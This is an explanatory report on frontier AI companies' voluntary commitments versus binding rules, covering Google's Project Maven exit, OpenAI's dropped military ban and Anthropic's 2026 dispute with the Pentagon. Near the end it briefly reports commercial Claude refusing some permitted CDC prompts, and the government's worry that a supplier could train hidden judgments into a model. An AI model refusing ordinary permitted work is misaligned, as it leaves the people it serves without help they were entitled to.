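# Voluntary commitments and binding rules for frontier AI companies: refusals of military work, promises to pause, and what each has changed

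## How a company's promise differs from a rule

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Since 2018, several of them have publicly refused certain military work, promised to stop training or releasing stronger models under stated conditions, and signed safety pledges with governments. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that draw on some of these promises, while the US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. When six companies signed a new pledge at the White House in September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would keep a "self-regulatory framework" for its major developers.

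A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. A binding rule is a duty that a court or regulator can enforce whether or not the company still agrees to it. The two can have identical wording. Suppose an invented developer, Fennick, promises outside testers thirty days with each new model before release. Eighteen months later, a rival is about to launch, Fennick's testers have had nine days, and its sales team wants to ship. Whether the testers get the other twenty-one days depends a good deal on where Fennick put the promise.

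### Five forms of the same promise

Fennick's chief executive might have made the promise only in an interview, in which case the chief executive or a successor can withdraw it. Nobody has defined "new model" or "outside tester", so a breach is hard to identify. The only outsiders who would know of one are the testers, who have probably signed confidentiality agreements. If a breach does become public, Fennick gets about a week of bad press.

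A published company policy is harder to drop because more people have to take part in the decision. The main examples are frontier safety frameworks, in which a company sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The company must publish the new text, with a log of changes, by the day it takes effect. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked. If a report of a breach proves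 true and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell its board, but telling the public is optional.

The company controls this whole process. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, observe that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several AI governance arrangements against standards from political theory, concludes that under developers' commitments generally, no institution can compel a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model. A company that breaks or weakens its policy mainly risks its reputation. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it weakened one in February 2026, even though the earlier text had contained an escape clause.

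If Fennick signs its promise with a government, it can no longer reword the text alone, although it can still decide what the words mean. The government may not check whether the company complies, either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the pledges that the Biden administration secured from 2023 onwards and found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor them. It scored sixteen signatories on thirty yes-or-no indicators, and the average score was 53%. Because it counted only what the companies had themselves disclosed, an outsider could not tell whether a zero meant that a company had broken a promise or had kept it without disclosing that. The September 2026 pledge is one page long and, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), states no consequences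 for a company that ignores it. President Trump described the pledge as "morally binding", a phrase quoted in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. In practice, a government that feels cheated has other ways to show its displeasure, and these may matter more to a signatory than anything in the text.

Courts can enforce a company's promise once it is written into a contract. If Fennick sells its model to a hospital chain and the contract requires the thirty days of testing, the chain can sue if Fennick later changes its mind and skips the testing. Other customers and the general public usually cannot sue. To that extent a contract term is a binding rule, but it exists only because Fennick agreed to it, and it binds only those who signed.

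It works less well when the buyer is the US government. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, explains why in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Federal agencies can end a contract for their own convenience and can direct changes to it. Under the standard procurement rules, a contractor who objects must typically keep performing and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. A ruling may come months or years after the disputed use. Many AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules, so the supplier has only the dispute rights it negotiated. If the agency gets the model as part of another contractor's software, the developer may have no direct say. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) notes that each purchasing route gives the company different rights and leverage.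 Tillipman thinks a developer's best protection is often technical, because it can detect or block a forbidden use only if it still controls the system on which the model runs.

A statute binds Fennick whether or not it agrees. Fennick can lobby the legislature to change the rule but can't change it itself. A regulator may have the power to demand the testing records, and can seek a fine if the testers got only nine days. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) ranks legal force in roughly this order, from weakest to strongest: guidelines that no one can enforce, rules that apply only to government suppliers, binding regulations and executive orders, and broad statutes with defined penalties.

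Even so, a statute can leave much to the company's judgment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act relies unusually heavily on industry self-regulation and gives providers significant discretion in interpreting their duties. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing its practices. A precise promise under outside inspection might therefore restrain a company more than a vague law would, though the company can withdraw a promise, unlike a law.

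### Why companies promise and governments accept

Some of the people who write these policies believe in them. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said the policy was originally meant to force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, start a "race to the top" among rivals, and inform later laws. It also judged that the policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but Williams and Freund support part of it. They count eleven other companies that have adopted such frameworks, and agree that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Whatever its motives, a company that sets an industry's early practice has an advantage when legislators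 look for an example to follow.

Voluntary commitments can also help a company attract staff and customers. Researchers who can build frontier models can choose their employer, and some care what their work is used for. Tillipman recounts that in early 2026 hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing a rival's limits on military use, and that a boycott by OpenAI's users helped push the rival's app to the top of the download charts. It is less clear how much customers generally reward good conduct. An article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) notes evidence that consumers look at the price and care little about corporate responsibility.

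The motive that economists have studied most closely is the wish to keep the law away. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) modelled it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, using pollution. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter rule, which costs them money and effort. Then the firms produce and sell. In simplified notation, consumers stay at home if

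U(V) ≥ U(V + R) − m − f

where U is a consumer's well-being, V the voluntary clean-up, R the further clean-up that lobbying would win, m what each consumer would spend on lobbying, and f each one's share of the cost of getting organised. Firms that want to avoid regulation raise V just far enough for this to hold. If organising is hopelessly expensive they need not bother, and if it is very cheap they may find it too costly to buy the public off. Voluntary restraint should therefore appear when a law is a credible threat but a difficult one to carry out.

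The paper tests the idea on seventeen toxic chemicals whose emissions no US rule then limited. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states where a larger share of residents belonged to conservation groups had lower releases. This evidence is only suggestive, because in 1987 the federal government began requiring firms to disclose their toxic releases.

In the model, such restraint can leave both firms and consumers better off, since neither side has to pay for the political fight. But Maxwell and his co-authors assume that the firms cannot reverse the voluntary clean-up, for instance because they have built it into the plant. A safety policy that a board can amend does not meet that condition. The public may give up the fight for a law in return for a promise that the company later withdraws.

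In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the result carries over to AI, which is uncertain, a joint pledge at the White House would reduce demand for a law more than one company's policy, however strict.

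Officials have their own reasons to accept a promise. A promise is quick because no legislature has to vote, and the White House described the 2023 pledges as ones the companies had chosen to undertake "immediately". It also draws on knowledge that the companies have and the state often lacks. Legislators struggle to keep up with the technology, and *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of general-purpose models, which entered the EU's bill so late that the provisions on them remained underspecified. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and follow one approach across several countries. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI models once they are in use, finds that self-regulation has an edge at one task, keeping a model's written reasoning open to monitoring, but rates it the weakest of the four overall. Several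 of the measures the paper considers need a trusted outside certifier, which an industry that only regulates itself does not have.

### Restraining a customer and restraining oneself

One of the two main kinds of stance frontier developers have taken is to limit military use. A company's usage policy, which sets the terms on which customers may use its models, prohibits certain uses, such as fully autonomous weapons. Because this limit restrains the customer, the company needs either the customer's consent or technical control, and it may have to find out what a military user is doing on a classified network. The opposing position is an "all lawful uses" term, a contract clause that lets the government use the model for anything the law allows.

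The case for that clause is serious. Elected governments, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for how they use force. A commander also cannot safely depend on a tool that its maker might switch off during an operation. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* accepts that the Pentagon should have the final say over lawful use and calls a company's ethical commitments "no substitute for public policy". It also argues that safeguards built into a model can complement the military's own oversight. The companies reply that the law has not caught up with what the models can do, so "lawful" may permit things that no legislature ever considered.

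The other stance is a promise to pause, which means to stop training or releasing more capable models for a period or until a condition is met. The company is restraining itself, so no customer has to agree to the pause, and none is likely to complain if it never happens. The company holds the evidence that would trigger a pause, and its own people would lose the most from one, because rivals that made no such promise could continue.

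### The government as customer, regulator and punisher

The US government has several roles in these disputes. It is a very large customer. According to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and the terms it demands can spread well beyond military systems. The government is also a regulator, which can turn a promise into a rule or decline to. It can also punish companies, for example through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, which excludes the product from them. The Pentagon announced one against Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use.

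An ordinary buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can shop elsewhere. A government can also shut the supplier out of other sales, so a company arguing over one clause may risk much more than one contract. A government's roles as customer and as witness to a company's promise can also conflict. Suppose the ministry that witnessed Fennick's testing pledge also wants the new model this week. The ministry is the only outside party with the standing to object to a nine-day test, and it now has a reason to keep quiet. Other parts of the government, such as a court or a legislature, may still check what a defence ministry does.

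### What to ask of each promise

The same questions apply to a refused contract and to a pledge signed at the White House. What did the company promise, in what words and in which of the five forms? Who could have enforced the promise, and could they have detected a breach? Did the promise lose the company contracts, delay its releases or hurt it in some other way? If not, it may never have been tested. How did the government respond, and in which of its roles?

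It is harder to establish what a promise changed, because that means comparing what the company did with what it would have done anyway. Companies publish accounts of their own compliance. Anthropic, for example, keeps a web page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. Such a page is better evidence of what a company claims than of what it did or why. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they did under each commitment within about six months, partly to show whether the pledge changed anything.

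Some clauses of a promise can last longer than others in the same document. The change log of Anthropic's policy lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, some of which added duties while others removed or loosened them.

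## Google and OpenAI withdraw their early limits on military work, 2018 to 2025

The first of these disputes began inside Google, over a contract that the company had kept quiet. The Pentagon's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch, so in April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, set up a team called Project Maven to work through it. In the Department of Defense's founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told the team to start with computer vision software that finds and classifies objects in footage and alerts an analyst. The software would first be used in the campaign against Islamic State. According to the Department of Defense, the team started with 38 classes of objects.

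Google joined in September 2017 on an 18-month contract, and the press revealed its involvement in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But according to internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018), Google's business development staff expected revenue from this kind of work to start at $15 million and eventually reach $250 million a year.

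By 4 April, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest. The signatories wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" (eWeek, 2018, *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project*). They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy against ever building "warfare technology". Fortune (2018) reported in May that about a dozen people had resigned.

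By June the letter had more than 4,000 signatures. On June 1 Greene told cloud staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google had not yet published a rule against such work, so the pressure came from employees it wanted to keep.

### What Google promised in June 2018

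Later that month Google published seven AI principles, followed by a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google said it would not design or deploy AI for "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also promised not to build tools that collect or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, though the same page mentions a "willingness to adapt our approach".

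The staff had asked for more than this. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" were also open to interpretation. Google had maintained that its Maven work was only image recognition and not harmful in itself, so the new pledge might not have barred it. Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an academics' letter against Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong" in an interview reproduced by Stanford CIS, but thought the surveillance pledge too loose, asking, "Who and what dictates the norm?" Only Google could decide that, because its own staff ran the reviews that applied the principles.

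The pledge seemed to contribute to Google's decision in October 2018 to drop out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said it withdrew because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles and because it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, adds that Google had wanted the Pentagon to split the work among several suppliers, and that it withdrew four days before bids were due.

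The Pentagon later cancelled JEDI and divided its replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Google and three other companies, as Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported in *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*. Withdrawing from JEDI therefore cost Google much less than $10 billion. The 2018 principles were still in force, but Google evidently did not read them as a bar to running a general-purpose cloud for the military. This suggests that the missing certifications and the single-supplier terms mattered a good deal in its 2018 decision to withdraw.

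### Who did the work after Google left

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, calls the loss of Google a major setback for the project. But the refusal did not immediately deprive the Pentagon of Google's algorithms, which supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

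Google also kept a small part in the project. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, wrote in an email to staff obtained by The Intercept (2019) that an unnamed contractor would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the contractor. Walker specified "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI", so the principles appear to have affected what Google would sell, although the Pentagon could still rent Google's servers.

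Other companies did the rest of the work on Maven. Microsoft received about $30 million for Maven-related work from 2019 and Amazon about $20 million from 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Pentagon's inspector general, cited by Tech Inquiry, counted three Maven contracts with ECS Federal and one with MORSE between September 2018 and February 2020. Palantir, a data-integration company, built the software through which most users now see Maven's output. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that Palantir and the defence startup Anduril simply "took over" from Google, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing. With so many suppliers, no single company could have ended the project by leaving.

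The project has since grown. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract above $1 billion by May 2025, when the platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a program of record, which DefenseScoop (2026) reports will give it stable funding.

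Google's exit may still have delayed the project. In a LinkedIn post, one member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul, arguing that without the delay, better software would have been analyzing the video. This is one participant's guess. Kraus also reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, so it is far from clear that a faster rollout would have saved anyone.

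The Pentagon responded to Google's refusal much as an ordinary customer would, finding other suppliers while continuing to buy from Google, including a cybersecurity deal through its Defense Innovation Unit. This response was unlike the supply chain risk designation that Anthropic received in 2026.

### OpenAI removes "military and warfare"

OpenAI's early limit was broader than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day OpenAI rewrote the policy to prohibit using the service "to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example and no mention of "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed the deletion, which OpenAI had not announced.

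The new wording bars particular uses of OpenAI's models instead of barring military customers altogether. Under the old wording, an army apparently couldn't even get help with procurement paperwork, which is now allowed. Help designing a missile is barred under both versions. Uses between these two are harder to classify. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the change could let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures", such as command and control systems, as long as nobody asked it to develop a weapon. Suchman thought it disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the system that directs it.

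OpenAI said the ban had been too broad. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it was "not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old wording. That was a fair reason to amend the ban, but OpenAI could have addressed it by keeping the words "military and warfare" and listing defensive cybersecurity as an exception, much as Google listed its permitted military work in 2018.

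The ban had probably not restrained anyone. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, read the new policy as shifting the emphasis to "flexibility and compliance with the law", and much weapons work is lawful. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) added approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses.

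### Google removes its list

Google kept its pledge about a year longer, until 4 February 2025, when it removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue, including the entries on weapons and surveillance. In the new text, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

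Google also made a less conspicuous change to how it weighs harm. In 2018 it applied a cost-benefit test only to technologies likely to cause "overall harm", and would proceed with those only where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It ruled out the weapons and surveillance work on the list without any such test. Under the 2025 principles, Google weighs benefits against risks for all of its work. Outsiders could have pointed to a weapon as a breach of the 2018 commitment, but it is much harder for them to show that Google has weighed benefits and risks wrongly, particularly when it does not publish its assessment.

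Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the reasons in *Responsible AI*, a post mainly about the company's annual safety report. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had published shared standards that did not exist in 2018. They also described a global contest for leadership in AI in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". In their view, "democracies should lead in AI development", and companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not mention weapons or surveillance.

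Others had made the argument more bluntly years before. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said in 2018 that the country would "be in trouble" if large technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the people who defend the United States should have its best technology. The war in Ukraine is the strongest example for this view. By May 2022, Kraus recounts, a US Army corps was using Maven to send Ukraine the approximate locations of possible Russian targets, and on its busiest day it sent 267. AI was helping a democracy resist an invasion, and a company that refused all such work would have refused to help Ukraine too. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you". Supporters also argue that better software can spare civilians and friendly troops by spotting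 what a tired analyst misses.

A Google engineer who had opposed Maven complained to Manson that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is too dismissive but agrees that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, since an army that can find targets faster may also strike more of them. The geopolitical case also explains only part of what Google did. It is a reasonable argument for building weapons but a weaker one for dropping the surveillance pledge. That pledge covered only surveillance that violated international norms, which a company that wants democracies to lead should find easy to keep refusing.

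### Whether the pledges failed

Google and OpenAI could delete their pledges at will, because both were only published policies. The pledges may still have had some value, since Google left its list in place for more than six and a half years after June 2018. Its staff had shown that they would resign over military work, and military AI was a small market for Google in those years. By 2025 the market was much larger and OpenAI had already loosened its own rule. Google probably kept the pledge for as long as it expected to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, although it did not mention money in its published reasons.

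There is some evidence that Google's pledge held for years and shaped what the company built, but little that OpenAI's did. Google built no successor to its Maven tools under that contract, limited what it would supply to the next contractor, and based the JEDI decision in some part on its principles. Its internal reviews may have stopped other projects that never became public. Google's refusal also affected who built the Pentagon's main targeting platform. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down before Maven, and one person who worked on the project told Manson that it "brought Palantir back to life". The Pentagon still got its software, though perhaps somewhat later. Google had promised only to restrain itself, and it did so for a time, but the employees who wanted less AI in warfare did not get that.

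### The contracts of July 2025

Five months after Google's revision, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, for a range of missions. The office's head, Doug Matty, listed warfighting first among the areas where the Pentagon would use commercial AI, ahead of intelligence and office systems.

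Google might have been able to sign under its 2018 principles, depending on what the Pentagon asked it to build, because a general-purpose model is not a technology whose principal purpose is to injure people. After February 2025 it no longer had to make that argument. According to the same announcement, the Pentagon was already offering generative AI models through Maven's platform, and CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude powered the platform's language features. Unlike Google's list, Anthropic's two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, were part of its agreement with the Pentagon. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove them.

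## Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that can analyse Top Secret documents. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In their later court case, the Pentagon offered no evidence that anyone there had raised a security concern about Anthropic before the dispute, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

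The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than an ordinary customer's. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But the same court found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

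### From negotiation to exclusion

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" term that would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that the company accepted about 98 to 99 percent of uses, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*.

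From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

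Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the demand a general policy. In an AI strategy memorandum, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* gave them 180 days. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates this memorandum and two others to 9 January. A concession to Anthropic would now have been an exception to Hegseth's own order.

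Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

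Anthropic then rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer, Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. Amodei wrote in his 26 February *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". O'Brien (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* that Anthropic was not withdrawing from the talks.

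Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as indispensable. The measures did conflict, since one would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon and the other would have forbidden it to, but the two views of Anthropic are compatible because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts. The threats make more sense together as two ways of applying pressure than as a judgment about risk.

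At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban.

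Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed. The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memorandum ordering the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The district court dates the memorandum to 5 March, while Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) dates it to 6 March.

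On 5 March Amodei tried to ease the dispute. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he offered to provide Claude to the Pentagon at nominal cost during the transition. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post in which he had accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. He had written the post within hours of the government's announcements and of news that OpenAI had reached its own Pentagon deal.

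### The Pentagon's case against a vendor's veto

The Pentagon argues first that elected officials have authority over the use of force, and Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions. They disagree about whether limiting a product is a military decision. Usually it isn't, because the buyer can choose another supplier, and the district court noted that everyone, including Anthropic, accepted the Pentagon's right to do that.

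That answer is weaker when the buyer cannot switch quickly. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and Hegseth's order allowed up to six months to replace it. Until a replacement is ready, a supplier's limit may leave a commander without a tool for a lawful task. If each supplier set its own limits, officers would also have to remember which tasks they could use each model for.

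The Pentagon also argues that such limits give the supplier a say in operations, because someone has to decide which cases they cover. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He took this as a demand for an "approval role". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

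Anthropic offered a clause, quoted in the blog post *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*, stating that the licence gave it no right "to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision‑making". This would have met much of the objection, but the contract would still have prohibited some lawful uses, and the clause leaves unclear what would happen if a commander lawfully chose one of them.

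In his 2 March memorandum supporting the designation, Michael also argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its limits. But according to undisputed evidence, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before approving it.

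The government's lawyers stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train its own "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivery. This argument is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic does train Claude to follow certain values, and tests can miss things. A supplier's safeguards can also get in the way even when the supplier means no harm. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

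However, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted the company, partly because of Anthropic's criticism in the press. Anthropic replied in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Signing the "all lawful uses" term would not have removed the risk, since a company could still tamper with its model afterward.

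The Pentagon's argument is a good reason for it to buy from another company, but not for the President to bar the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, which is the court's example of what his order prohibited.

### Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons

Amodei does not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. He defines them as weapons that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets, and accepts that they may prove critical to national defence. But he argues that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them, that a mistake could kill civilians or US troops, and that a company should not knowingly supply a product that puts either group at risk. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and the Pentagon did not accept.

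The Pentagon could reply that it tests models too and knows far more about weapons. In its court evidence, Anthropic itself stressed how thoroughly the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude. Anthropic presumably knows more about how its models fail. That is a strong reason for the Pentagon to listen, but it doesn't obviously entitle Anthropic to make the final decision. The argument also weakens as models improve, and Amodei does not say in his statement what test a model would have to pass.

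Suppose dozens of armed drones approach a base too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and Claude chooses which ones the guns fire at. No human is in the loop, so this seems to be a fully autonomous weapon by Amodei's definition. But the court describes the contractual limit as one on "lethal autonomous warfare", and shooting down an uncrewed drone need not kill anybody. The base commander might also prefer an unreliable defence to none. Anthropic's argument is much stronger when the target is a person and a human has time to decide. The example also supports the Pentagon's position, because it shows how much could depend on a supplier's choice of words.

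### Anthropic's case on surveillance

Anthropic's main argument about surveillance would apply even if Claude never made a mistake. Amodei points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can automatically combine records that may reveal little individually into a picture of anyone's life, and it can do this on a huge scale. Existing law was not written with such surveillance in mind.

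A defence agency could buy a year of phone location records for a large city and ask Claude to list everyone who attended a protest and whom they met afterwards. If the purchase and the analysis were both lawful, the "all lawful uses" term would allow this and Anthropic's limit would presumably forbid it. The people on the list would probably never find out, and without a warrant application no judge would have to approve the search beforehand. Cases like this are the strongest argument for a supplier's limit, because the usual checks on the government may not operate.

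Now suppose the agency is looking for a foreign spy and asks Claude to search the same records for phones that repeatedly appeared near a naval base. Anthropic supports lawful counterintelligence, but this search would also cover the records of a great many Americans. The two sides could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as "mass" surveillance.

The Pentagon's best response is that Congress should close any gap in the law. Amodei himself says the government's purchases of data have already met bipartisan opposition in Congress, so legislators know about the issue and could act. Anthropic's refusal doesn't stop them from acting or the government from hiring another company. That makes the refusal easier to defend as a matter of conscience, but it also means the refusal protects the public only if other capable suppliers refuse too.

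### What the refusal cost and gained

Anthropic lost the two-year agreement it had made with the Pentagon in July 2025. It soon lost business with civilian agencies too. According to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, ended its OneGov contract with Anthropic, and the State Department switched its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI. Three other deals fell through, and some potential partners delayed talks.

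More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

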